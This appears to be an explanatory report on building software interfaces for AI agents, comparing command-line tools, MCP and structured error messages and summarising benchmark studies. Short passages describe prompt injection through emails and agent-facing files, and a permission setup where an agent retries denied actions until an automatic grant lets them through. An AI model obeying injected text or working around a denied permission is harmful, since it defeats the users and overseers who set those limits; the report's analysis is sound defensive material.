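# Designing software for AI agents: effects on oversight and security

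## What does it mean to build software for AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Building software for agents means giving programs inputs, outputs, documentation and error messages that such a model can use without a person operating them. Most existing software is designed for a person who looks at a screen, clicks or types, and can guess from experience what an unclear message means. Researchers were designing interfaces for language models by 2024, and by 2026 several companies that sell tools to programmers, including the hosting and network company Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe, were changing their products so that agents could use them. Some in the industry call this work "agent experience", after "user experience". In *What Is Agent Experience (AX)?*, Anthony (2025) defines it as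 designing a product so that agents can interpret it and operate it reliably on their own.

A person may later check an agent's work by reading the text that a program returned to it. Outsiders can also try to influence the agent through that text. Changing the text can therefore affect oversight and security as well as the agent's performance.

### How an agent operates a program

The language model inside an agent only produces text, and a program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. Suppose someone asks an agent to free space on a server by deleting old database backups. The harness combines the request, its own standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools into one body of text, called the context. The model reads the context and writes a tool call, such as a command to list all backups. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, which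 may allow it, forbid it or refer it to a person. If the call is allowed, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the end of the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next call, perhaps one that deletes the October backups. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply instead of a tool call, which the harness shows to the user.

In such a setup, the only information the model gets about the server is the text that comes back. When a command succeeds silently, nothing in the context shows that it succeeded. When a command prints four hundred lines of progress messages, they all enter the context and usually stay there for every later step. Developers measure context in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Each model can take in a limited number of tokens, and providers generally charge by the token. *You Need to Rewrite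 Your CLI for AI Agents* (Poehnelt, 2026) adds that agents reason less well as irrelevant material accumulates. Poehnelt, who built a command-line tool for Google Workspace mainly for agents, bases this on experience and gives no measurement.

The shared context also makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent follow their instructions by placing text in material it reads. This can work because the user's request and the contents of, say, a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same context.

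*CLI statt API* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares several ways an agent can reach an online service. The most direct is the service's API, the interface through which one program requests data or actions from another. With an API, the agent has to assemble the address, data and credentials for every request, and guess again after each error. A command-line interface (CLI) is a program that responds to typed commands with text, and an agent can run it as a person would. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which a service describes a set of ready-made tools to the agent and returns their results. Both a CLI and an MCP server normally pass their requests on to the service's API.

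Developers disagree about which route suits agents best, and much of the disagreement concerns tokens. An MCP server typically places the descriptions of all its tools in the context before the agent does anything. Cornelißen reports counts by the developer Mario Zechner, who found that the MCP server for Playwright, a program that controls web browsers, used 13,700 tokens to describe 21 tools, and the one for Chrome's developer tools used 18,000 to describe 26. A CLI uses no tokens until the agent asks it for help. Zechner also objects that every MCP result must pass through the context before the agent can save it or combine it with another, whereas on a command line the agent can save output to a file or filter it, then read only what it needs.

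Poehnelt points out in MCP's favor that it lets an agent call a function with typed arguments instead of composing a command string with correct quotation marks. The number of tokens an MCP server uses also depends on its design. *Building a CLI for all of Cloudflare* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes an MCP server that covers the company's entire API, nearly 3,000 operations, in fewer than 1,000 tokens. Zechner's figures are therefore evidence about two particular servers more than about the protocol.

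### Where the idea came from

In 2024 John Yang and colleagues published SWE-agent, a system in which a language model works on existing software projects. They called the layer between the model and the machine an "agent-computer interface", by analogy with the human-computer interface. They found that designing this layer carefully made agents noticeably better at navigating code, editing it and running tests. The finding shifted some attention from the model to the software it uses.

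In *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) take the argument further and want developers to redesign the software itself. They see SWE-agent as adapting an agent to software written for people, and they regard such adaptations as transitional. They define an agent interface as "a software interaction layer designed for machine invocation" and give it three properties: structured inputs, explicit semantics and deterministic execution. That is, the interface accepts only arguments of stated types, each operation's effect is explicitly defined, and the same call in the same circumstances does the same thing.

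For Wang and colleagues, the basic unit of such software is the "invocable capability", a small, self-contained function that an agent can execute without human intervention. A traditional feature might be a web page for managing backups. The corresponding capabilities would be "list backups", "delete one backup" and "restore one backup", which an agent could combine in an order that no designer had foreseen. Each capability should have a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, side effects and the ways it can fail. People can do without much of this information because they infer what is missing, but Wang and colleagues hold that agents often cannot.

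This position paper contains no experiment, so it supplies vocabulary more than evidence. Its definition requires deterministic execution, but its account of capabilities requires only behaviour consistent enough to plan with. The weaker requirement is more realistic, because a command to delete every backup older than thirty days will delete different backups tomorrow. The paper leaves several problems open, including how large a capability should be, how to prevent misuse, and how to serve people and agents with the same system.

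A more concrete proposal comes from Yang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *CLI-Anything*, who build command-line wrappers around desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and the 3D program Blender. A graphical interface, they observe, compresses the state of a project into pixels and relies on pointing and continuous attention. They describe what an agent needs in its place as a contract with six parts, H = (S, C, I, R, V, D):

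- S is the saved state of the work, including its history.
- C is the vocabulary of commands.
- I is the set of commands for inspecting the state without changing it.
- R is the step that renders or exports a result, using the real application.
- V is the set of checks on that result.
- D is the information by which an agent finds and installs the tool.

Separating I from C lets an agent look before it acts, and V guards against a program reporting success without producing the expected result. For example, the GIMP wrapper runs the real program, then raises an error if the expected image file does not exist, whatever GIMP reported. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to software whose files or functions a wrapper can access. An agent still has to use the graphical interface when the software's state is opaque or when only the screen shows whether an action worked.

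Poehnelt draws the sharpest contrast between designing for human developers and designing for agents. Poehnelt argues that tools for people should be discoverable and forgiving, because people explore and make small mistakes. Tools for agents should be predictable and have several layers of defence, because an agent can issue a command that is fluent, well-formed and entirely wrong. Poehnelt is less consistent about how to act on this, first calling it "a losing bet" to retrofit a tool made for people, but later advising most teams to do roughly that, by keeping the coloured output and interactive prompts and adding a second, structured path in the same program. The later advice better fits the open problem of serving both people and agents, and it is the option that is feasible for a company with existing customers.

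### The design practices and their reasons

*Structured output.* Tables in a terminal are easy for people to read but hard for programs to interpret, because columns shift and long values may be cut off. JSON, a text format that gives each value a name, avoids these problems. Cloudflare's new command-line tool, `cf`, prints JSON by default. It sends results to one output channel and progress messages and errors to another, so a second program can process the results without cleaning them first (Copes, 2026, *How to use cf, the new Cloudflare CLI*). Many commands in the older tool, Wrangler, print tables, and only some accept the `--json` option. According to Copes, this is why agents add the option to every Wrangler command. Poehnelt's tool also accepts JSON as input. Describing a new spreadsheet takes ten separate options on a conventional command line, but Poehnelt's tool takes a single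 block of JSON with the same structure as the request that the API expects.

*Meaningful exit codes.* Every command-line program returns a number when it finishes, and zero conventionally means success. Many programs return 1 for every kind of failure. The manual page for GitHub's *gh-skill* lists 0 for success, 1 for an error, 2 for a cancelled command and 4 for missing authentication. These codes let a harness distinguish missing authentication from other errors without interpreting the error message. An exit code is still only the program's own report, and Yang and colleagues treat it as weak evidence unless a further check confirms the result.

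*Machine-readable descriptions of commands.* A full manual fills an agent's context, and a stored copy goes out of date. Poehnelt's tool instead has a `schema` command that returns the parameters, response types and required permissions of any one operation on request. `cf` has a similar command and also a search function. An agent can enter "create a DNS record" and receive up to five matching commands, with the best match first.

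Building software for agents also means naming commands consistently. Different teams wrote the roughly 280 commands in Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, so `d1 info`, `hyperdrive get` and `workflows describe` all perform the same kind of lookup. Cloudflare reports that an agent that has seen one form will expect it elsewhere and call a command that does not exist. The company now generates its commands from a schema that enforces a single vocabulary, which requires `get` instead of `info`.

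Many tools pause to ask "Are you sure?" or to offer a menu, but tools for agents take every choice as an option in the original command. This is because a harness that runs a command unattended may be unable to answer a question, leaving the command to wait until it times out. Cloudflare's rule is that the option for skipping confirmation must always be `--force`. Since nobody sees a confirmation question from the tool, the decision has to be made elsewhere. The harness can show the user its own approval prompt, or the tool's written guidance can tell the agent to ask first, as some of Poehnelt's instruction files do for commands that write or delete.

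*Strict input checks.* Instead of making typos as people do, agents tend to produce plausible strings with the parts in the wrong places. Poehnelt mentions file paths that lead out of the working folder, query parameters inside a document's identifier, and text that the agent has encoded once and the tool encodes again. The Google Workspace tool therefore writes files only within the current folder and rejects identifiers containing invalid characters. Poehnelt writes that "the agent is not a trusted operator" and compares this principle with the ordinary rule that a web service must validate user input.

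*Short or filtered output.* Everything a tool returns enters the agent's context, including irrelevant material that a person would scroll past. According to Poehnelt, a single raw Gmail message can take up a meaningful share of the context. To limit this, software can let the agent request only the fields it needs, such as a file's name and type, and return long lists one page at a time. However, a filter can also remove the field that would have revealed a mistake.

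*Dry runs.* In a dry run, the program processes a command and reports on it without carrying it out. Poehnelt considers this most important for operations that create, change or delete data, where an invented parameter can cause data loss and not just an error message. Some dry runs check more than others. Poehnelt's version checks the request locally, without contacting the service. This can establish that a request is well formed, but the tool has to query the server to list the backups that a command would delete.

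*Non-interactive login.* Signing in usually involves a browser, a redirect and perhaps a puzzle meant to exclude machines, and Anthony describes these steps as potential dead ends for agents. The common alternative is a token, a secret string that a person creates beforehand and stores where the tool can read it. `cf` supports both methods. Its browser login requests hundreds of permissions because the tool covers the whole Cloudflare API, while a token can be limited to the permissions that one job needs. Anthony quotes John Gren of the API company Gravitee, who favours short-lived tokens and narrow consents. Chatterjee (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, calls sign-up "a wall built for humans" and introduces temporary accounts, which let any agent put a program online in seconds without logging in.

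*Files written for agents.* `llms.txt`, a plain-text file at the top level of a website, links to the pages a language model should read to understand the site. Postman, which sells API tools, lists it as one way agents discover a service. `AGENTS.md` sits in a code repository and holds instructions for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or which conventions to follow. The one in Poehnelt's repository warns agents working on the code that other agents will call the tool and that its inputs may be hostile. A skill file explains how to do a particular task with a particular tool, and Poehnelt ships more than a hundred. Adding `.md` to the address of any Stripe documentation page returns a plain-text version of the page. Because all these files are meant to steer agents, they are also a possible route for prompt injection.

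### One command, two users

An invented example shows how the practices combine. A company keeps weekly backups of a database called `orders`, and on 5 December 2026 somebody wants to delete those older than thirty days. A tool for people might handle it like this:

```
$ backups clean orders
Delete backups older than 30 days? [y/N] y
Cleaning up... done

  BACKUP         AGE        SIZE
  1 November     34 days    2.1 GB
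  25 October     41 days    2.0 GB

2 backups removed, 4.1 GB freed. 4 recent backups kept.
```

If the person's account lacks the right to delete, the same tool prints:

```
Sorry, we couldn't delete your backups.
Please check your permissions and try again.
```

A version for agents takes every choice in the command and returns named fields, with exit code 0:

```
$ backups delete --database orders --older-than 30d --json
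{
  "status": "ok",
  "dry_run": false,
  "deleted": [
    {"id": "orders-2026-11-01", "size_gb": 2.1},
    {"id": "orders-2026-10-25", "size_gb": 2.0}
  ],
  "kept": 4
}
```

When the token lacks the right to delete, the command returns exit code 4 and this:

```
{
  "status": "error",
  "code": "permission_denied",
  "message": "This token can list backups but cannot delete them.",
  "missing_permission": "backups:delete",
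  "deleted": [],
  "retry": false,
  "next_step": "Ask the account owner to grant backups:delete."
}
```

With `--dry-run` added, the successful command would return the same two identifiers under the name `would_delete` and leave the backups in place.

The second error message helps prevent several mistakes. An agent that took "try again" literally would repeat the command with the same token and fail again. The empty `deleted` list shows that nothing was deleted, so there is no half-finished work to deal with, and the last field directs the agent to a person. Existing tools fall somewhere between the two versions. Copes found that when an agent uses `cf` to list programs with a token that lacks the necessary permission, the tool returns an authentication error with its code and advice to check the token's permissions, but does not name the missing permission.

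The version for people also has advantages. It shows each backup's age, which a person would check when deciding about a thirty-day limit, and it asks for confirmation before deleting. The agent's version deletes without asking, so the harness's permission rules determine whether a person sees the command before it runs.

### Who is building for agents

Cloudflare has publicly gone furthest in building software for agents. In April 2026 it wrote that, increasingly, "agents are the primary customer of our APIs", and released an early preview of `cf`, a command-line tool. Cloudflare's *Introducing cf* (2026) announced the open beta on 28 September and described the tool as covering the entire API. Copes counts more than 2,900 commands and reports that `cf` will replace Wrangler, which Cloudflare will maintain for 18 months after the beta ends. According to company figures that Cornelißen cites,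 agents accounted for a quarter of Wrangler's use in March 2026 and 48 percent in the week before the September launch. Agents also used almost twice as many different commands per day as people did. Cornelißen notes that Cloudflare did not explain how it tells agents from people.

Agents make 70 percent of the command-line requests for Stripe's API resources and account for nearly 40 percent of the traffic to its documentation, according to Banna in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Cornelißen dates these figures to June 2026. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports that agents once made up less than 5 percent of documentation traffic and that their traffic grew tenfold during 2025. The company has responded with an MCP server, plain-text documentation and a command-line service that lets agents set up hosting and databases from 49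 providers.

GitHub's own statements describe additions to its existing command-line tool, although Cornelißen lists the code-hosting company with Cloudflare and Stripe as a firm that is rebuilding its command line for agents. GitHub (2026) added a command, `gh skill`, that installs skill files for several competing coding agents, and in its documentation it justifies collecting usage data by saying that "agentic adoption of GitHub CLI" is growing. Microsoft's Playwright project similarly now has a CLI, which its documentation recommends to coding agents because it uses fewer tokens than the project's MCP server.

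Cloudflare reported in October 2026 that almost 100,000 online shop domains offered agents shopping tools through WebMCP, which lets a web page describe its functions to an agent (*How Commerce.com and Cloudflare are getting storefronts ready for AI agents*, 2026). Cloudflare switched the feature on across all the shops at once, so the number measures availability and is little evidence of demand from shopkeepers or agents.

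Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the products in question. The one broader survey, Postman's for 2025, suggests more limited adoption. Anthony reports that 24 percent of its respondents designed APIs with agents in mind, while 60 percent designed primarily for people. The survey predates the 2026 launches, and the share designing for agents may well have risen since.

People who expect this trend to improve oversight point to its structured data and commands. A program can search and compare named fields, and a harness can match a rule against `backups delete` far more easily than against a series of mouse clicks. Explicit permissions can also restrict an agent in advance. Banna describes spending limits for each provider and separate credentials that, by default, keep an agent in a development environment and away from the live product. According to Anthony, Gren wants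 agents to stay within their permissions and leave an explanation of what they did. Well-defined interfaces seem likely to help with both.

The opposite expectation is that software built for agents will be harder to oversee and secure. Wang and colleagues foresee that screens will often become secondary, kept for supervision, debugging and exceptions. People would then lose familiarity with the work, because agents would do it through channels that few people read. When a company removes a confirmation question or sign-up page to help agents, it also removes a step where a person was present. Tools that cover an entire API let a mistaken agent do more damage, and every new file or field that agents read is another place where an attacker can put instructions.

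## Do interfaces designed for agents make them work better?

Interfaces designed for agents sometimes make them work better, by amounts that vary widely with the model, the task and the harness. The early evidence looked stronger. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared purpose-built commands with a plain Linux shell on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real bugs in Python projects. An agent solves a task if the project's tests pass after the agent's repair. Running on GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18.0 percent of the tasks with the new commands and 7.3 percent with the shell.

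That figure is somewhat inflated, because the SWE-agent runs began with a worked demonstration and those shell runs did not. When the shell agent also had a demonstration, it solved 11.0 percent, which reduces the gain to 7 points. When neither agent had one, the gain was 9 points.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time. Success fell to 10.3 percent without the special editing command, and to 15.0 percent when that command no longer rejected edits with syntax errors. A file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time worked better than one that showed 30 lines or the whole file. The agent succeeded less often with a search command that stepped through matches one by one, as human text editors do, than with no search commands at all (12.0 versus 15.7 percent). With the stepping command, it tended to look at every match until it had used up its budget or its context.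 A single short list of matches avoided this.

Newer models seem to gain less from interfaces designed for agents. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 65 bug-fixing tasks with six different sets of tools, running every combination ten times. By design, none of the tool sets let an agent do anything it could not already do in a shell. Each model solved about the same share of tasks with all six.

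Adding small, separate tools for searching, viewing and editing made the agents succeed more consistently. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the chance that nine attempts at the same task would all succeed rose from 2.0 to 9.4 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 25.2 to 28.3 percent, and for Kimi K2.5 from 26.6 to 28.0 percent. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which the weakest model produced most often. The two stronger models used more tokens with the tools, because using the tools split up work that a single shell command could have combined.

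Letting the agent write blocks of Python instead of separate tool calls cut steps by 41.6 percent and tokens by 56.3 percent with similar success, but made Qwen3Coder-30B and Kimi K2.5 slightly less consistent. A tool that accepted searches in ordinary language led agents to more relevant files but also more irrelevant ones, and their final repairs hardly became more varied. Tools for writing down thoughts or hypotheses made little difference, because the models mostly recorded reasoning they would have produced anyway.

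Better models may explain why Xu and colleagues did not find a gain as large as SWE-agent's, since these models make fewer mistakes in a shell. Another possible explanation is that SWE-agent automatically checked the syntax of every edit, which a plain shell does not do, and Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded additions of that kind. The two studies also used different tasks, so we cannot tell from them how much each explanation contributes.

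### The same operations through MCP and a command line

A fair comparison of MCP with a command line must give the agent the same abilities through both. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) wrote one list of operations for each of three simulated environments and presented it to the model either as MCP tools or as commands. The same program checked and carried out the chosen action in both versions. The agents did household chores in ALFWorld, looked for products in WebShop and performed simple experiments in ScienceWorld, all through text. Six models each attempted 334 tasks both ways, giving 2,004 pairs of runs.

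The table gives the results for three of the models. A model call is one request to the model for its next step. Each arrow goes from the command-line result to the MCP result.

| Environment | Model | Tasks solved (%) | Model calls per task | Tokens per call (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-14B | 56.7 → 20.1 | 46.9 → 57.1 | 4.46 → 4.50 |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 → 95.5 | 15.2 → 15.3 | 3.10 → 3.08 |
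| ALFWorld | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 → 67.2 | 30.2 → 27.1 | 3.48 → 3.55 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-14B | 22.0 → 35.0 | 14.2 → 9.6 | 4.26 → 3.23 |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 79.0 → 82.0 | 11.2 → 10.9 | 4.13 → 4.10 |
| WebShop | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.0 → 74.0 | 9.1 → 8.4 | 3.57 → 3.92 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3-14B | 28.0 → 24.0 | 14.0 → 13.8 | 4.78 → 5.06 |
| ScienceWorld | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 64.0 → 66.0 | 13.6 → 12.7 | 6.51 → 6.74 |
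| ScienceWorld | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 42.0 → 48.0 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 5.87 → 6.31 |

Many of these differences amount to a few tasks in a hundred and could be due to chance. The differences for Qwen3-14B are larger, but MCP did not have the same effect in ALFWorld as in WebShop. In ALFWorld, the model used about 55,000 more tokens per task with MCP, almost entirely because it made ten more calls of the same size. It also solved far fewer tasks, and an agent that has not finished keeps working until it reaches a limit. In WebShop, the model used 35,000 fewer tokens per task with MCP, because it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens in each. These two reductions are probably connected, because every call includes the history of the run so far.

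The notation explains some of the difference. In one WebShop run, the apostrophe in "men's dress shirts" left a command with an unclosed quotation mark. The agent had to try again and later ran out of steps, while the agent using MCP completed the task. MCP lowered the rate of failed attempts in WebShop for all six models. For Qwen3-14B, however, the rate fell by only 1.1 percentage points, and in ALFWorld it was 22.6 percent with both interfaces. The interface had a larger effect on what the model chose to do. With MCP in WebShop, for example, it clicked more and searched less.

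In 94.3 percent of the pairs, the two runs diverged in a way that mattered, usually near the start and usually because the model chose a different action. Each run's separate history then influenced every later choice. This is why the same interface can cost more on one task and less on another, and why it is hard to predict which will happen without running the test. Shi and colleagues also tried having the harness keep a valid choice of action and ask the model to correct only how it was written. This raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three environments with both interfaces.

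These environments offer only a few operations, whereas a commercial MCP server may describe dozens of tools. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested the official GitHub server, which has 44. They used seven harnesses (the "scaffolding" of the title) and five models, though not in every combination. The task was always the same: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. They checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

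In thirteen cases, the same harness and model completed the job through both MCP and the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical runs, the highest token count was typically about 1.5 times the lowest. Variation of that size could explain nine of the thirteen ratios, so they call the comparison inconclusive.

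The ratio of 29 comes from one run, in which a small model in OpenAI's Codex harness made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens. Codex sends all 44 tool descriptions with every request, so a model that repeats itself uses those tokens again each time. The Hermes harness fetches descriptions only when the model requests them, and its MCP runs used a median of 71,000 tokens, compared with 217,000 for the harnesses that send every description. Hermes was the only harness that worked this way, so its other features may explain the difference.

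The harness affected token use much more than the interface did. With the command line alone, the median completed run used 14,660 tokens in pi, a minimal harness, and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the second figure comes from only two runs. Someone who changes both the harness and the interface could easily credit the interface with a saving that came from the harness.

Agents failed equally often with MCP and with the command line, in three of nineteen runs each. Failed runs took 12.9 percent of estimated spending with MCP and 2.2 percent with the command line, because the MCP failures happened to involve more expensive combinations of harness and model. Together they cost 41 cents, against 6 cents for the command-line failures. A single run can also change the MCP percentage substantially. It was above 40 percent until the researchers corrected a mistake in their configuration and repeated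 the affected run.

Agents also often ignored the interface they were given. In a separate experiment, the researchers connected the GitHub MCP server in 21 runs but left other routes to GitHub open. The agents used only MCP tools in six runs, only the shell in six, both in six, and no tools in three. Prompting them to use a particular interface made little difference. Removing the credentials for the other route worked better, but even then only 11 of the 17 MCP runs with recorded tool calls used MCP tools exclusively.

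Comparisons that do not check which tools an agent called may therefore be measuring a mixture of MCP and shell use. If an agent given MCP tools does the job through the shell instead, the run still counts as an MCP run and makes MCP appear to use fewer tokens than it does. Practitioners have published estimates that MCP uses roughly 3 to 35 times as many tokens as a command line, but these are hard to interpret without such a check. The same problem affects some of the thirteen ratios above, but not the results of Shi and colleagues, whose agents had only one way to act in each run.

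### Screens that people and agents share

Some agents operate software through its ordinary screens, looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing. This is harder than it may seem. Yang and colleagues, whose CLI-Anything replaces clicking with commands, point out that playing a card in a computer game by clicking can involve many different cursor paths, timings and screen positions, while a command to play it always has the same form.

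Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, kept the screen and changed its design. They started from Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, a standard checklist for software that people use, and looked for advice that fails when the user is an agent. A message that appears briefly, or only under the cursor, may fall between two screenshots. A gesture borrowed from the physical world, such as swiping to turn a page, may mean nothing to the model. They added four rules:

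- Keep important states visible.
- Keep layouts and controls consistent.
- Provide explicit controls for each step, including going back.
- Write documentation as procedures that an agent can follow.

They then built pairs of interfaces with similar functions. One version in each pair followed Nielsen's list, and the other added the new rules. In one pair, the original required dragging an image to rotate it, and the revised version had buttons for this. With all four rules, success rose from 13 to 59 percent for an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B, from 12 to 54 percent for OpenCUA-7B, and from 21 to 61 percent for Agent-S3, a system that combines two models. The agents also finished faster.

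These gains are the largest in any of the studies here, but they would probably be smaller in a typical product. The researchers used small models and wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed. A rotation button, for example, will do little for an agent that rarely needs to rotate an image.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the two versions for appearance, ease of interaction, layout and general usability, and most judgments were ties. However, participants looked at six screenshots from each version and did not use the software, so the test could miss problems that appear only in use. For example, one of the rules favours a single clear path through a task, although the researchers accept that people may benefit from having several. An experienced user would not notice from a screenshot that a shortcut was gone.

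### Instruction files

Documentation written for agents helped considerably in those tests. On its own, it raised Qwen3-VL's success rate from 3 to 38 percent. Instruction files for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, have done less well.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files written for coding agents help them complete tasks. Four combinations of agent and model worked on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a file the agent had generated and, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file. Compared with no file, generated files raised costs by 20 and 23 percent on the two sets and slightly lowered success on both, though the drops could be chance. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 percent, which could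 also be chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files.

The agents did follow the files. They explored and tested more, which is largely why they cost more. Overviews of the repository did not help, perhaps because agents can navigate the code without them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements that the project's README does not cover.

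A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found no clear effect on success. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three repositories with no context file, with the full file always in context, or with reference pages the agent could consult. In that order, the pass rates were 53.3, 55.6 and 55.6 percent for Claude Code, and 58.8, 56.9 and 52.9 percent for Codex. These results add only modest support because, with at most 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. The runs that nearly succeeded are more useful evidence. In those runs, the agents typically knew enough about the repository but made a mistake in the code or chose the wrong approach, which a file of background information would not have fixed.

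One file, which warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, did save time. With that warning in its context, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24 percent sooner. Khatri noticed this after the main analysis, in only five tasks, but the mechanism is plausible. Because a warning about slow tests saves work while an instruction to test everything adds it, differences in what the files say may also help explain why an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that `AGENTS.md` files reduced running time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs.

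All these studies judged the agents by whether tests passed. Developers also write instruction files to enforce conventions that tests may not check, such as naming rules and preferred libraries. Agents generally follow the instructions, so the files may well be useful for that purpose even if they do not help agents solve more tasks.

### Should the tools change, or the models?

Wang and colleagues want developers to redesign software for agents, and some toolmakers already add command options that models keep inventing. These toolmakers reason that a model's guess reflects what many other tools do, so it is often sensible and people might make it too. An agent that guesses correctly also avoids rereading the manual in every session. Critics reply that a mature tool should not change its commands to match a model's mistakes. Different models may guess differently, and a later model may stop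 making the mistake.

Gloaguen and colleagues note that model companies now train their models on the tools in their own harnesses, which can improve coding ability substantially. This complicates comparisons of interfaces, because a model may perform better with an interface it was trained on than with one that is otherwise better designed.

A similar argument favours the command line, since models' training data contains decades of manuals and examples for Unix commands and far fewer descriptions of MCP tools. If familiarity were decisive, small models should do better with the command line, but Alier Forment and colleagues found mixed results. Their smallest model was cheapest to run with a shell in a minimal harness. However, it failed the job in only two combinations of harness and interface, both of which used the command line, and it succeeded with MCP in the same two harnesses.

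Liu and colleagues would divide the burden between the model and the interface while keeping the software usable by people. *Designing APIs for Agents* (2026), an opinion piece from Freestyle, a company that sells virtual machines, goes further and argues that designing for agents makes code clearer to the people who review it. It advises against default values, because an agent can easily fill in every field and a reviewer can then see exactly what the code requests. It also recommends specific field names, because a field called `name` might hold a display name or an identifier and agents will use it inconsistently, whereas `displayName` leaves less room for error. Finally, it argues that an API should reject a value in the wrong form instead of quietly correcting it, so that the same thing is always written the same way.

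The advice about names should help anyone who reads the code. The case for removing defaults is weaker, since a reviewer who has to read thirty completed fields may overlook the one that matters. The piece suggests separating the less important fields with a comment. It supports its claims with examples and experience from Freestyle's own product, and does not report a test with reviewers. Many experienced command-line users would say that consistent names and useful help text were always good design, and that agents have mainly given companies a commercial reason to fix tools that people already found difficult.

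Changes that remove a real ambiguity seem the safer choice, because people still benefit from them when the models change. Features that compensate for a particular weakness may not stay useful. The small tools that made Qwen3Coder-30B more consistent already make stronger models use extra tokens. *Designing APIs for Agents* acknowledges that its own advice would have been wrong for GPT-4.5 and might not apply to GPT-6.

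## How do error messages change what an agent does next?

After a failed call, an agent can repeat the call, change it, try another route, or stop and tell the user. Adding one sentence to the error message can change which it does. In most tests, clearer error messages help agents finish more tasks. They may also make an agent stop when it should, depending mainly on whether the message gives the reason for the failure and whether it suggests another way forward.

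*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors into four kinds by the response each requires. The table applies these kinds to the invented backup tool from the first section.

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The backup service is overloaded | Wait, then repeat the same call if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | The age limit must be a number of days, and the agent wrote "a month" | Correct the value that the error names and call again |
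| Unrecoverable | The token can list backups but not delete them | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | The command fails without giving a reason | Find out more, then retry, change the call or report the problem |

"Permission denied" belongs in the third row. Repeating the call will not grant the missing permission. Another command might well delete the same backups, but somebody may have withheld the permission on purpose, and the agent usually cannot tell a deliberate limit from a mistake in the settings. The user can find out, so the agent should report what it tried, what the service refused and what remains undone. It can still finish any part of the job that does not need the permission.

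*AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents can access, treats denials as normal. In its "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for the access it lacked and, if that information is available, specifies what it was. At the other extreme, a language model grants permissions automatically while the agent retries until the action succeeds, so a denial only delays the agent.

### Telling an agent how to fix a call

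*Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) compared three error formats on an API that converts recipes. The ten tasks broke rules that a model could not easily guess, such as a requirement for one certified brand of gluten-free flour. In the generic format, the agent learned only that the recipe had failed validation. The plain-English format described the broken rule. The structured format added named fields containing the change to make. Each model attempted every task three times with each format, for a total of 30 runs per model per format. It could retry up to five times in each run.

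| Model | Generic error (% solved) | Plain English (% solved) | Structured, with the fix (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The structured format raised success by 36.7 and 40.0 points over plain English on the two Anthropic models. The 13.3-point gain on GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance (p = 0.435). The Anthropic models also used about half as many tokens per solved task with it than with plain English, because they needed fewer retries.

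The experiment does not establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that structure caused these gains, because the structured errors also contained the literal fix, which Canedo had deliberately removed from the plain-English ones. When a recipe needed a certified brand, an agent with the plain-English error had to guess which brand, while an agent with the structured error could copy the name. A fairer test would include the same fix in the plain-English error. An earlier version of the experiment accidentally came close to this test. Its plain-English messages included the fixes, and the two formats roughly tied. This suggests that the fix matters more than the fields around it, though the evidence is weak because the task descriptions in that version also gave away some answers.

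Results on individual tasks show the same pattern. On the flour task, the three models together succeeded in all nine runs with the structured error and in one of nine with the plain-English error. On a meringue task, the plain-English error already identified the ingredient to leave out, and the models succeeded in all nine runs with each format. They did slightly worse with the structured error on one task that involved scaling quantities (six of nine runs, against eight of nine with plain English), where they sometimes applied a suggested amount to the wrong ingredient.

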